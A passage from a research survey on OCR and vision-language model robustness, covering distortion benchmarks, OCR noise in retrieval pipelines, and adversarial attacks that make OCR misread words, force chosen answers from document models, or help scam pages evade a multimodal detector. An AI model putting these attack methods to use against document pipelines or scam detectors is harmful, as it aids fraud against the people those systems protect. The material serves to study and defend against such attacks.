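Let A<sub>clean</sub> be a system's accuracy on clean images and A<sub>c,s</sub> its accuracy under distortion *c* at severity *s*. The ratio of the two is the retention. With N combinations of distortion and severity, the average and worst-case retention are

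$$\text{RCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c,s}\min\left(\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}},\,1\right) \qquad\qquad \text{WCR} = \frac{\min_{c,s} A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The cap at 1 keeps a lucky improvement under one distortion from cancelling out a loss under another.

A third measure, monotonicity, describes a distortion rather than a system. It checks whether accuracy keeps falling as severity rises. If M models each face S severities, and r<sub>m,s</sub> is the retention of model *m* at severity *s*, then

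$$\text{MON} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(S-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{s}\mathbb{1}\left[\,r_{m,s+1} > r_{m,s}\,\right]$$

The sum counts the steps at which a model did *better* after the image got worse.

Suppose a model scores 80% on clean images and 76%, 60% and 64% at three severities of one distortion. Its retentions are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.80, so the average is 0.83 and the worst case is 0.75. Accuracy rose at one of the two steps between severities, so monotonicity is 0.5.

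### Why the distortion that did the most damage was left out

Cheng and colleagues started by testing 18 candidate distortions, each at four severities, on six models with 100 questions. To make severities comparable across distortions, they used LPIPS, a distance based on how a trained image network responds to two images and meant to reflect how different the images look to people. For each distortion, they searched for settings that gave distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 from the clean image.

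The table shows eight of the 18 candidates. The last column gives the published monotonicity scores as counts out of 18 steps, three for each of the six models.

| Distortion | Average share of accuracy lost (%) | Steps at which accuracy rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixelation | 46.1 | 5 |
| Glass blur | 44.5 | 6 |
| Elastic deformation | 31.0 | 2 |
| Motion blur | 29.2 | 7 |
| Colour shift | 23.0 | 3 |
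| Snow | 21.7 | 4 |
| Gaussian noise | 11.9 | 7 |
| Frost | 2.0 | 5 |

Distortions matched for perceptual distance were not equally harmful. Frost and pixelation changed the images by the same four amounts, but pixelation lowered accuracy over 20 times as much. A distance that treats the whole image alike doesn't measure whether the change falls on the strokes of the letters. Some of the rises in the last column may be due to chance, since each accuracy is based on only 100 questions.

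Pixelation, which replaces small blocks of the image with single colours, did the most damage. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because even moderate pixelation made characters unrecognisable and the questions effectively unsolvable. A wrong answer on such an image, as on an unreadable level 5 text, would not be evidence of a weakness in the model.

The case for excluding pixelation is not clear-cut. Cheng and colleagues kept glass blur, which displaces and smears pixels as textured glass would, though it did almost as much damage. They don't report asking people to read the distorted images, so the line between "hard" and "unsolvable" rests on their judgement. They also brought pixelation back for a small experiment with pairs of distortions at medium severity. Their figures imply that pixelation alone lowered GPT-5.1's score by only about 2.7 percentage points in that experiment, so the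 text must have remained readable at some settings.

In the same experiment, pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate losses. Several milder pairs caused a smaller loss than the sum.

The final test uses glass blur, motion blur, elastic deformation, colour shift and snow, each at three severities. The settings for each severity are fixed and only approximate the LPIPS distances. Colour shift, for example, moves the red, green and blue layers of the image apart by up to 3, 4 or 5 pixels.

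### Documents hold up better than charts

Worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on documents and similar images, and 0.676 on charts, tables and geometry. The gap in average retention was much smaller, with means over the 18 systems of about 0.94 and 0.91. Most distortions did little harm to either group, but the worst one harmed charts, tables and geometry much more.

| System | Documents etc., clean accuracy (%) | Worst-case retention | Charts etc., clean accuracy (%) | Worst-case retention |
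| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7 | 0.920 | 71.5 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 0.799 | 71.8 | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6 | 0.882 | 49.7 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 0.875 | 78.2 | 0.624 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 0.753 | 26.4 | 0.805 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was the most accurate of the 18 systems on clean images of charts, tables and diagrams. Multiplying that accuracy by the share it retained under the worst distortion gives 49%. Gemini-3-Flash scored almost seven points lower on clean images but got 62% under the worst distortion. Someone who used the clean scores to pick a model for photographed charts would therefore pick the wrong one.

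The chain in the bottom row is the only system that retained more on charts than on documents, but its score on chart questions was already low with clean images. GPT-5.1 answered 49.7% of these questions when it saw the clean images but 26.4% when it received only the extracted text, which probably left out much of what a chart or diagram conveys. High retention can therefore reflect a low starting score.

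Retention can also fall even when accuracy under distortion improves. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason step by step about charts, tables and diagrams, its worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594. But its clean accuracy rose from 49% to 76%, so its accuracy under the worst distortion rose from about 31% to 45%.

Colour shift was one of the main causes of the gap between charts and documents. At its highest severity, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such images depend on fine visual cues. For instance, a reader may have to match a thin coloured line in a chart to the legend, but can often guess a smudged word in a letter from the words around it.

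The size of the gap depends on which distortions are in the test. Cheng and colleagues repeated their selection 1,000 times on resampled pilot questions, and colour shift was among the five distortions selected in only 44% of the runs. The gap might have been smaller with defocus blur instead of colour shift. The researchers also chose distortions partly for how well they separated models, and don't claim to simulate real damage to documents.

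### When a higher severity is easier

Saxena and colleagues tested 42 distortions at low, mid and high severity, along with seven on/off changes such as flipping the image. Most of their questions concern ordinary pictures, so the results are better evidence about vision-language models in general than about OCR. On MMBench, a broad set of these questions, reducing the brightness to a tenth lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 points, while glass blur lowered them by 8.1 even at low severity. Separate figures for the Qwen models show drops of 4.0 points for brightness and 7.0 for glass blur.

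The darkened picture looks far worse to a person than the glass-blurred one. Saxena and colleagues think the explanation is that the models process images in small square patches. Darkening a patch leaves the edges inside it in place, while glass blur moves them. Stretching, bending and resampling an image also disturb the patches, and did the most harm at the higher severities. Strong JPEG compression, by contrast, lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points.

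Severity is a better guide within one kind of distortion. For the Qwen models, the losses from enlarging the image artificially rose from 2.3 to 13.1 to 28.7 points across the three severities. But the losses from glass blur fell as severity rose, from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points. One possible reason is that the published settings for glass blur change only the width of the blur, and a wider blur may smooth over the displaced pixels and make the image easier for the model to read again.

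Saxena and colleagues checked every combination of model and distortion for such reversals, in which the loss shrank when severity rose. They found at least one in 30.2% of the combinations on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions that depend more on reasoning. If severity had no effect, the three losses would come in random order and about 83% of combinations would contain a reversal.

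These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because even the smallest shrinkage counts. The MMMU-Pro test had only 532 questions, so one extra right answer, worth 0.2 points, could produce a reversal. On MMBench, where the models depended more on the images, severity and loss were fairly well correlated (0.71, versus 0.34 on MMMU-Pro).

### What the errors do downstream

When OCR misreads a distorted page, the errors can also harm systems that use only the extracted text. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. If OCR produced the collection, its errors can cause the search to miss the right passage or the model to misread it. The paper's test, OHRBench, has 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions.

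They wanted OCR errors that were realistic but came in different amounts, so they distorted pages and ran real OCR systems on them. Two annotators tuned the distortions. One applied them, and the other tried to pick out the artificially damaged pages. They continued until the second could no longer tell these from naturally damaged ones. Of the resulting eight distortions, four leave the text clear (such as a slight rotation) and four make it hard to read (such as creases, shadows or scattered specks). Zhang and colleagues combined them in three ways:

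| Intended strength | Distortion applied to each page |
| --- | --- |
| Mild | One weak distortion |
| Moderate | One strong distortion |
| Severe | Two distortions picked at random |

They then ran three OCR systems, MinerU, GOT and Qwen2.5-VL, on all three versions, which produced nine noisy collections.

The recipe doesn't guarantee that every page gets steadily worse. If the program picks evenly from the eight distortions without repeating one, about a fifth of the "severe" pages get two weak ones. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by plotting the results against the noise ratio, which measures the actual damage. It is the share of questions for which the passage containing the answer and its OCR version matched by 95% or less.

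Once the noise ratio exceeded 0.6, both retrieval and answering were worse by nearly half than with error-free text for most of the systems tested. Performance fell more on questions about tables, formulas and charts than on questions about plain text, although the distortions should mainly have affected text recognition. This fits the weakness Cheng and colleagues found, but here the language models received only text.

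The type of damage OCR does matters more than the number of passages it damages. Zhang and colleagues also made versions with only formatting noise, such as stray bold markers and line breaks. At the severe end, formatting noise affected 61% of the questions and misread text affected 66%. But formatting noise reduced performance by at most 12.7% in retrieval and 9.1% in answering.

A lower edit distance from the correct text does not always mean better retrieval. On undistorted pages, MinerU had a lower edit distance than another system, Marker (0.24 against 0.28, where 0 is perfect), but retrieval scored 50.1 with MinerU's output and 56.6 with Marker's, compared with 70.0 with the correct text. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* found a similar mismatch between character error rate and correct answers.

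### Are random edits a fair substitute for OCR errors?

Many robustness tests scatter wrong characters through clean text instead of running OCR on an image. This is easy and lets the tester set the exact error rate, but real OCR errors have more structure. *Optimization of Image Processing Algorithms for Character Recognition in Cultural Typewritten Documents* (Dias and Lopes, 2023) gives examples from Portuguese archives, where the software read the report number "3089" as "3" and "P.I.D.E.", the initials of the former secret police, as "P.T.D.E.". OCR can also join two words, split one, or produce a valid word with a different meaning.

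When OCR misreads a character, the wrong character tends to resemble the right one. *NAT* (2020) contrasts uniform noise, in which every wrong character is equally likely, with the errors of the Tesseract engine, which often turns "I" into "1" or "$" into "5". King and colleagues' level 1 prompt suggests swapping neighbouring letters, a common typing mistake that would be odd for software that works from letter shapes.

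The pattern of errors also depends on the software. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that language models from different providers made different kinds of errors on 18th-century Russian texts, though one error they shared was replacing the letter "ï" with "i". *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* notes that vision-language models may silently modernise spelling, and that two systems with similar CERs can make quite different errors. Vision-language models can also put the text of a page in the wrong order, which adding random typos cannot simulate. In OHRBench, they did badly on questions that required joining paragraphs correctly, while MinerU, which uses layout rules, came close to the result for correct text.

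Testers can choose among several ways of producing OCR errors:

| Method | Control over CER | Realistic letter confusions | Lost lines and wrong reading order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edits | Exact | No | No |
| Edits based on measured OCR errors | On average | Yes | No |
| OCR of artificially distorted pages | Indirect | Yes | Yes |
| OCR of real scans | None | Yes | Yes |

In the second method, explained in *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024), a program lines up OCR output with the correct text and counts how often each character is replaced, dropped or added. It then introduces errors into new text with the same probabilities. Doubling all the probabilities doubles the expected CER. *Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction* (2019) found that programs for correcting OCR text worked better when trained on this kind of realistic noise than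 on uniform noise. Distorting pages and reading them back is more thorough, but *Scrambled text* (2024) describes it as computationally intensive and technically awkward, because a program must first lay out suitable pages.

### Classifying misread papyri

The most direct comparison of random and real errors comes from ancient Greek papyri. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) examines how accurately software must read the handwriting for its output to be useful. Repushko and Chepel took published editions of 63,846 texts, removed everything that isn't visible on the papyrus, such as the spaces between words, and added errors until each text had an exact CER between 1% and 50%. Small models trained on clean text then classified or dated the damaged versions, and separate methods searched them. The table gives the highest CER at which the models or search methods kept, on average, 90%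 of their score.

| Task | Highest CER (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Tell everyday documents from literature | 20 |
| Sort documents into four types | 7.5 |
| Sort documents into 16 subtypes | 5 |
| Search for words and phrases | 5 |
| Date a document | 3 |

There is no single error rate at which OCR text becomes unusable. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (Badamdorj, Ben-Shalom and colleagues, 2020) cites an older conclusion that up to 40% noise did not harm text classification. That may be true of the texts in the older study, but it would be a poor rule for papyri. Documents are relatively easy to tell from literature because their vocabularies differ so much, but dating a papyrus may depend on a few letters.

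Repushko and Chepel then ran a handwriting recogniser, Anagnostes, on images of 373 papyri that it had not seen in training. Its median CER was 22%. For each transcription, they made a synthetic version by damaging the correct text to the same CER. The models scored 0.82 when sorting the real output into four types and 0.50 when sorting the synthetic versions. (The score is the F1 averaged over the types, and always guessing the most common type gives 0.12.) The models also did better on the real output when dating the texts.

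They believe this is because real errors come in runs, which leaves longer stretches of text intact. As a rough calculation, if each letter has an independent 22% chance of being wrong, a five-letter sequence survives with probability 0.78<sup>5</sup>, or 29%. If the same number of errors come in runs of ten, about 70% of five-letter sequences survive. Several of the models in the study detect short letter sequences, and far more of those would be intact.

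Random edits therefore made these classifiers look much more fragile than they were, and the thresholds in the table are probably too strict for real OCR output. This result comes from one recogniser and an unusual text, full of standard formulas and without word spaces. But OCR-style confusions also did much less harm than swapped letters in Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

Random edits can also make a system look more robust than it is, because a run of real OCR errors may erase the most important line, such as "call this number now" on a scam page. A tester can check for this by distorting the screenshots, running the detector's own OCR on them, and recording both the character error rate (CER) and which phrases were lost.

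## Can an attacker make OCR read a different word?

Blur, creases and random edits cause errors that nobody chose, but an attacker with a copy of the OCR model can calculate which pixels to change so that it returns a particular wrong word while people still see the right one. King and colleagues wrote their level 4 texts to imitate the worst result of such an attack, a text that means the opposite of the original.

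### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training an OCR model means adjusting its internal weights until it returns the right text for each image. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels instead. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and t′ the text the attacker wants. If f gives the model's output, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the target, the attacker's problem is

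$$\min_{x'} L(f(x'), t') \quad \text{such that} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the loss for the *correct* text instead.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for a solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack possible with gradients alone. The gradient shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would lower the loss. Each step moves every pixel a small distance α in the helpful direction:

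$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{k}), t')\right)$$

The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8/255, it moves a pixel that started at 120 and has reached 130 back to 128.

The budget ε limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. An attack on a 960 by 540 screenshot can alter all of its more than 500,000 pixels at once. Their small effects on the loss add up, so changes that people can barely see may be enough. Raising ε can't weaken the best possible attack, because every image allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. A particular search can do worse with a larger budget, though, because it may not find the best image.

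Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) 100,000 times from random points around the same image to check whether it was missing better solutions. The final losses were very similar, which suggests that a much stronger attack would be hard to find with gradients. They tested classifiers that assign a single label to a digit or small photograph, whereas a targeted attack on OCR has to produce a whole sequence of chosen characters.

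### Turning words into their antonyms

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked an alpha version of Tesseract 4 with full access to its model. This version cuts a page into lines. As its network moves along a line, it gives a probability for every possible character at each position, and several positions can cover one letter. "c, a, a, blank, t, t", for instance, collapses to "cat". The probability of a text is therefore the sum over all the sequences *a* that collapse to it:

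$$p(t' \mid x') = \sum_{a} \prod_{i} p(a_i \mid x')$$

The loss is −log p(t′ | x′), so it falls as the target becomes more likely. Song and Shmatikov didn't set a fixed ε. They added a penalty for changing the image and minimised the total:

$$c \cdot L(f(x'), t') + \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the image change small and making the target more likely. Unlike a per-pixel limit, the penalty on image change lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest stay the same.

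The researchers chose 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "presence" and "absence" or "ascend" and "descend". They rendered the words in four typefaces, each in four styles, and tried to make Tesseract return the antonym. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Typeface | Regular | Bold | Bold italic | Italic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arial | 94 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
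| Courier | 79 | 97 | 93 | 93 |
| Georgia | 92 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Times New Roman | 88 | 92 | 97 | 90 |

Tesseract recognised at least 97% of the unaltered words in every style. The altered words look almost the same as the originals. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, the two extremes of brightness. The distance between an original and its altered image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values, averaged about 3. Turning two pixels from black to white would give a distance of 2.8, but the attack made smaller changes to more pixels.

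Song and Shmatikov then attacked whole documents, using emails from Hillary Clinton's published correspondence. In one, NATO welcomes President Obama's decision to "substantially increase" the number of US forces in Afghanistan. They altered the image in two places, and Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" both times, so the United States seemed to be withdrawing troops while its allies sent more. In another email, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19.

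The NATO example shows that the size of an image change is a poor predictor of its effect on the text's meaning. Tiny pixel changes reversed the message, though only four of about a thousand characters in the returned text were wrong, a CER of roughly 0.4%. King and colleagues' level 4 texts imitate the reversed meaning of such an attack but not its precision, since they differ from their originals by 212 characters on average.

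### From a misread image to a wrong label

When a classifier processes the OCR output, the wrong text doesn't have to make sense to a person. Song and Shmatikov relied on this to attack two classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Their program looked for words in each review that it could replace with similarly spelled ones to push the classifier towards the wrong label. They then altered images of the reviews so that Tesseract would return the replacements. In one review, Tesseract read "a whole lot of fun" as "a whole lot of junk". This and a few other changes lowered the classifier's score for "positive" from 0.91 to 0.07.

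The test used 250 reviews from each of two collections, one of short reviews and one of longer ones. Tesseract returned the attacker's intended text in 92% of cases on the short reviews and 88.7% on the longer ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on the short reviews and to 0% on the longer ones. The original labels remain correct, because misreading a page doesn't change what it says.

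Song and Shmatikov measured the fall from 100% only on reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly and that the text attack had already turned into errors. On ordinary short reviews, the classifier was right 78.4% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that an image can deliver a successful text attack almost every time, but not how often an attack on a randomly chosen review would work. The short-review classifier was also simple, based on word counts. To push the classifier's score for the right label below 0.1, the program had to replace 30% of the words on average, which would look very odd to anyone who checked the OCR output.

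The attack also worked with more than two labels. Song and Shmatikov altered images of 250 posts from four newsgroups, and the classifier assigned 86.3% of the resulting texts to the topic they had chosen.

### Why the attack was hard to use elsewhere

Song and Shmatikov needed full access to Tesseract and to the classifier, which is realistic for open-source software but not for a private service. Their altered images didn't work on other OCR systems, including an older version of Tesseract that recognises one character at a time. They also didn't work reliably in other documents, because Tesseract's output for a word depends on the words around it. An attacker therefore can't make one altered image of "increase" and expect Tesseract to misread it in any document.

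Another system, OCRopus, first turns every pixel fully black or white, which removes almost all of a faint perturbation, but an attacker can still flip whole pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) attacked black-and-white images of four-letter words and counted a success only when Tesseract 4.1.1 returned a different English word. An attack on "idle" succeeded after five iterations.

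Tesseract also sometimes returned nothing when an image had too much noise. It returned nothing for one altered word whose distance from the original was 2.34, less than the average for the successful attacks. This makes attacks on paper documents difficult, since the changes have to be large enough to survive printing and scanning. Song and Shmatikov did get Tesseract to read a printed and scanned "superiority" as "inferiority", but the distance was 14.3, about five times the usual distance, and the word was visibly noisy.

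### Forcing answers from newer document models

Some newer systems skip the separate OCR step and answer questions directly from the image. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (*Counterfeit Answers*, 2025) used PGD to attack two of them, Pix2Struct and Donut, with full access to the models. They tried to force fixed replies such as "No Answer" on 1,000 invoices with five questions each. They saved the altered images as files and tested them on fresh copies of the public models, so the attack had to survive ordinary image processing.

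When the attack targeted one question, Pix2Struct gave the chosen reply in nearly 100% of cases, with a pixel budget of 8/255. Donut did so in just under 80%, with a budget of 32/255. Unlike Song and Shmatikov's antonyms, the chosen reply didn't have to look like the text on the page. Altering only a small square in the corner of the document still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct, though the budget inside the square was 96/255. It worked less than 20% of the time on Donut.

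Controlling several answers at once was much harder. With two target answers, the success rate on Donut fell to almost zero, while the rate on Pix2Struct declined more gradually. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the exact question in advance, which is plausible if a company automatically asks the same question about every invoice. The attacker might then need only one wrong answer, such as the amount to pay.

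### When the attacker sees only the returned text

An attacker who sends images to an online OCR service usually gets back only text, without gradients or scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether text alone is enough to attack DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that transcribes whole pages. They added random noise patterns to a page, compared the returned texts, and used the differences to estimate which direction of change would help the attack. They compared texts with a similarity score, ρ, which works like the ROUGE-L F1 score but counts matching stretches of characters instead of words. Identical texts score 1.

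Their pilot in August 2026 produced some severe failures on DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages. On one page, the altered image looked much like the original, but the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The model kept repeating a passage about schoolchildren, along with parts of its own instructions. Correcting that output would take at least 19,636 edits, whereas Song and Shmatikov's NATO attack, which also left the image looking nearly normal, changed four characters.

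The formal results were much weaker. Sun and colleagues decided in advance that an untargeted attack would succeed only if ρ fell to 0.05 or less. None of the nine English pages they completed at ε = 8/255 reached that threshold. Even the demonstration page narrowly missed it, at 0.0571. The threshold is very strict. A transcript could lose most of its text and still count as a failed attack, so the nine failures don't mean that the transcripts were usable.

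Targeted attacks failed. On a demonstration page, the OCR output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters, but the target phrase never appeared. In the available tests on Chinese pages, the output didn't change.

This is weak evidence that DeepSeek-OCR resists attack. The method allowed at most 181 queries per page and tried only four random directions at each of 20 steps, for images with very many pixels. The test also saved every image as a JPEG, which can erase the small differences the method relies on. On the other hand, Sun and colleagues had not yet compared the attack with ordinary noise or run the same clean page repeatedly to see how much the output varies. Some of the dramatic failures may occur because the model is generally unstable, in which case an attacker could cause them without a clever search.

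A larger experiment also found that an attack changed models' answers far more often than it controlled them. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, altered images at ε = 16/255 and compared 6,615 pairs of answers from open vision-language models. The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, but any trace of the attacker's chosen content appeared in only 0.756%, and the exact phrase appeared in two pairs. Another attack might insert the chosen content more often, because the second stage of this one partly erased the details of the target.

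### What happens as the budget grows

Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, used untargeted attacks to try to make homework that people can read but OCR can't, so that students couldn't simply paste it into a chatbot. Their strongest pixel attack, ADBA, needs only the text that the OCR software returns. They applied it to selected lines of university assignments and measured the CER for those lines alone and for the whole page.

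| ε | EasyOCR, lines (%) | EasyOCR, page (%) | Tesseract, lines (%) | Tesseract, page (%) | GOT-OCR2, lines (%) | GOT-OCR2, page (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| 16/255 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| 32/255 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| 64/255 | 49.8 | 8.1 | 48.6 | 7.9 | 57.9 | 1.7 |

Up to 32/255, a larger budget made almost no difference, and the page-level CER of two engines fell slightly. Between 32/255 and 64/255, the CER on the attacked lines rose to around 50% or more for all three engines. A test that stopped at 32/255 would have made the engines look safe. However, 64/255 is a quarter of the full brightness range, and King and colleagues found the noise clearly visible at 32/255.

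GOT-OCR2 is a vision-language model built to read whole pages. It made many errors on separate lines even at the smallest budget, but almost none on whole pages. Salaun and colleagues conclude that it uses the rest of the page to compensate for local noise, but their figures give this only limited support. From 32/255 to 64/255, its page-level CER rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for Tesseract and 2.4 for EasyOCR, so the attack damaged the three engines' pages by similar amounts. GOT-OCR2's low error on whole pages probably comes mostly from averaging a few damaged lines with many intact ones. Page context clearly helped it to some extent, since it struggled with single lines cut out of a page. Its exact scores are uncertain, because another test in the same study gives it a CER of 30.7% on clean versions of the assignments.

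Simple visual tricks generally disrupted OCR more than the pixel attacks did. When Salaun and colleagues combined wider spacing, uneven letter opacity and slanted stripes, Tesseract's character error rate on the assignments rose from 2.3% to 100%. But four readability experts found diagonal stripes unreadable, especially for skimming, though they all found vertical stripes readable. The protected pages used 25-degree stripes, so some of them may have been hard for students to read too.

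### Text that people can read and models can't

An attacker can also hide text from a model without calculating any pixel changes. For *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 383 such images in a test called AdvSpot. The images contain 13 types of difficult text, including mirrored words, letters made of dots, and words blended into the scenery of an AI-generated picture. They kept only text that two annotators had transcribed the same way, a reasonable check that people can read it. The model must answer a question about one piece of text, such as what a particular sign says, and mark where the text is.

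The best general model tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answered 47.6% of the questions correctly. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored 26.5%, GPT-5.5 24.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.9%.

A separate experiment used 500 pairs of images with the same words in the same places, one plain and one altered. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the questions correctly on the plain images and 25.8% on the altered ones. With mirrored text, its accuracy fell from 99% to 2% because it couldn't recognise the words, though it located them almost as precisely as before.

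Cao and colleagues trained this model to do better and called the result ArmorOCR. In the first stage, a teacher copy of the model received the correct text and an easier-to-read version of each image, such as one that had been shrunk or flipped back. A student copy received only the original image and learned to match the teacher's answers. The second stage rewarded the student for locating and transcribing text correctly.

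| Type of text | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | After training (%) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended into an AI-generated picture | 5.7 | 82.9 | 8.6 |
| Letters made of symbols | 0.0 | 68.6 | 8.6 |
| Mirrored | 20.0 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Low contrast | 45.7 | 42.9 | 74.3 |
| Tiny | 60.0 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Stylised letters | 30.0 | 26.7 | 63.3 |
| All 13 types | 29.8 | 57.1 | 47.6 |

The training nearly doubled overall accuracy. The improvement was largest for patterns that a program can easily generate in large numbers, while scores for low contrast, tiny text and stylised letters fell slightly. The model learned more than the exact patterns in its training data. Its accuracy rose from 7.5% to 59.3% on 400 new images that belonged to four familiar types but were made with different generators and settings. On SmuggleBench, an independent collection of hidden text, the score rose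 only from 13.3% to 17.1%.

AdvSpot tests recognition, and its images aren't optimised against any particular model, so its results are weak evidence of how well ArmorOCR would withstand PGD.

### Is modern OCR safer, or only harder to steer?

The failed attack on DeepSeek-OCR doesn't show that it is safer than the 2018 version of Tesseract, because the attackers had different levels of access. Song and Shmatikov could calculate gradients, as could Pintore and colleagues, who controlled single answers from newer models. Sun and colleagues saw only the returned text. DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, so an attacker could use gradients against it too, but the pilot didn't test this.

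Better evidence supports the claim that making a model give any wrong output is easier than making it give a chosen one. An attacker who wants one particular wrong word may also have to keep the rest of the page correct so that nobody notices the change.

Modern models' reliance on linguistic context could help or hinder an attacker. In an example in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR and Qwen2.5-VL transcribed natural text perfectly but recognised hardly any words in random text. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional engine, still got most of the random words right. A model that relies on context may be harder to fool into reading a word that makes no sense in the sentence. It might be easier to make it read "increase" as "decrease", since both fit.

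Song and Shmatikov point out that defending a model by training it on attacked images is harder for OCR than for a classifier with a few labels, because the possible wrong outputs include every string. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) proposed cleaning the image before recognition and tested this on collections of handwritten characters. They note that existing defences often reduce performance on clean images and remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them.

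The difficulty of making OCR return a chosen word protects some uses more than others. A fraudster who wants to redirect an invoice payment has to make the software return a particular account number, but a scammer trying to get past a scam detector may only need OCR to miss or misread the words that reveal the scam.

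## What happened when the five levels were used on a scam-page detector?

King and colleagues attacked their scam-page detector by altering the text and screenshots at the same time, then retrained it on examples of such attacks and attacked it again. At the highest level, the original detector caught 4% of scam pages and the retrained one caught 99.4%. Because both were altered together, the effect of the text changes can't be separated from that of the image changes. King and colleagues also tested the retrained detector only on kinds of attack it had seen in training.

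### The detector and its results

The detector combines an image network, MobileNetV3-Small, with a small language model, BERT Mini, which processes the text from Tesseract. Together they take up about 30 megabytes, so the detector can run in a browser, even on a phone.

King and colleagues trained the detector on 100,000 screenshots of harmless pages and 6,512 of scam pages. They tripled the scam set by adding altered copies, in which they changed the colours or cropped the margins and had a language model replace words with synonyms. The detector had therefore trained on scam texts with synonyms before they tested it on level 2.

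Without an attack, the detector caught nearly all unfamiliar scam pages. Scammers usually run campaigns, in which many websites show the same or a similar page. When King and colleagues left each of ten campaigns out of the training data in turn, the detector caught 99.3% of the pages from the missing campaigns. It also caught 97.8% of 137 scam pages that they collected months later. These figures and all those below are detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

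The adversarial test used 500 harmless and 500 scam pages. It paired each text level with a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on the screenshot, and the pixel budget ε doubled from each level to the next. The numbers of missed pages in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Text level | Image budget ε | Caught before retraining (%) | Scams missed | Caught after retraining (%) | Scams missed |
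| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 96.8 | 16 | 99.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/255 | 81.6 | 92 | 99.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8/255 | 84.0 | 80 | 99.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 16/255 | 56.4 | 218 | 98.2 | 9 |
| 5 | 32/255 | 4.0 | 480 | 99.4 | 3 |

At level 5, the first version of the detector caught barely more scams than random scoring would, which is about 1% of them.

The retraining mixed attacked examples with clean ones, a method called adversarial training. Each pass through the data contained 10,000 clean pairs of screenshot and text, plus 2,000 attacked pairs from each of the five levels, so half of the 20,000 pairs were attacked.

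### Did the text or the image cause the drop?

The text and image perturbations grew stronger together, so it's unclear from the results which of them fooled the detector. Between levels 3 and 4, for example, detection fell by almost 28 percentage points as the text went from partly misleading to inverted and the pixel budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

It is unclear whether the image did most of the damage at level 4. The level 4 texts had only slightly more changed characters than the level 3 texts, but a few reversed claims could matter more than many typos. Similarly, although the detector's image network supplies 576 of the 704 numbers that reach the final network, the final network can give a few of the text numbers a lot of weight.

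It is also unclear whether a scammer could use the level 4 attack without visitors noticing the noise. King and colleagues describe the noise at 16/255 as "only slightly noticeable" in the body of the paper but "clearly perceptible" in the appendix. The drop to 4% came at 32/255, an extreme attack that real visitors would probably notice.

### Was level 3 easier than level 2?

Before retraining, the detector caught 12 more scam pages at level 3 than at level 2, although both the text and the image attack were supposed to be stronger. The standard error gives an idea of how much such a difference varies by chance. For two independent samples of 500 pages, it is

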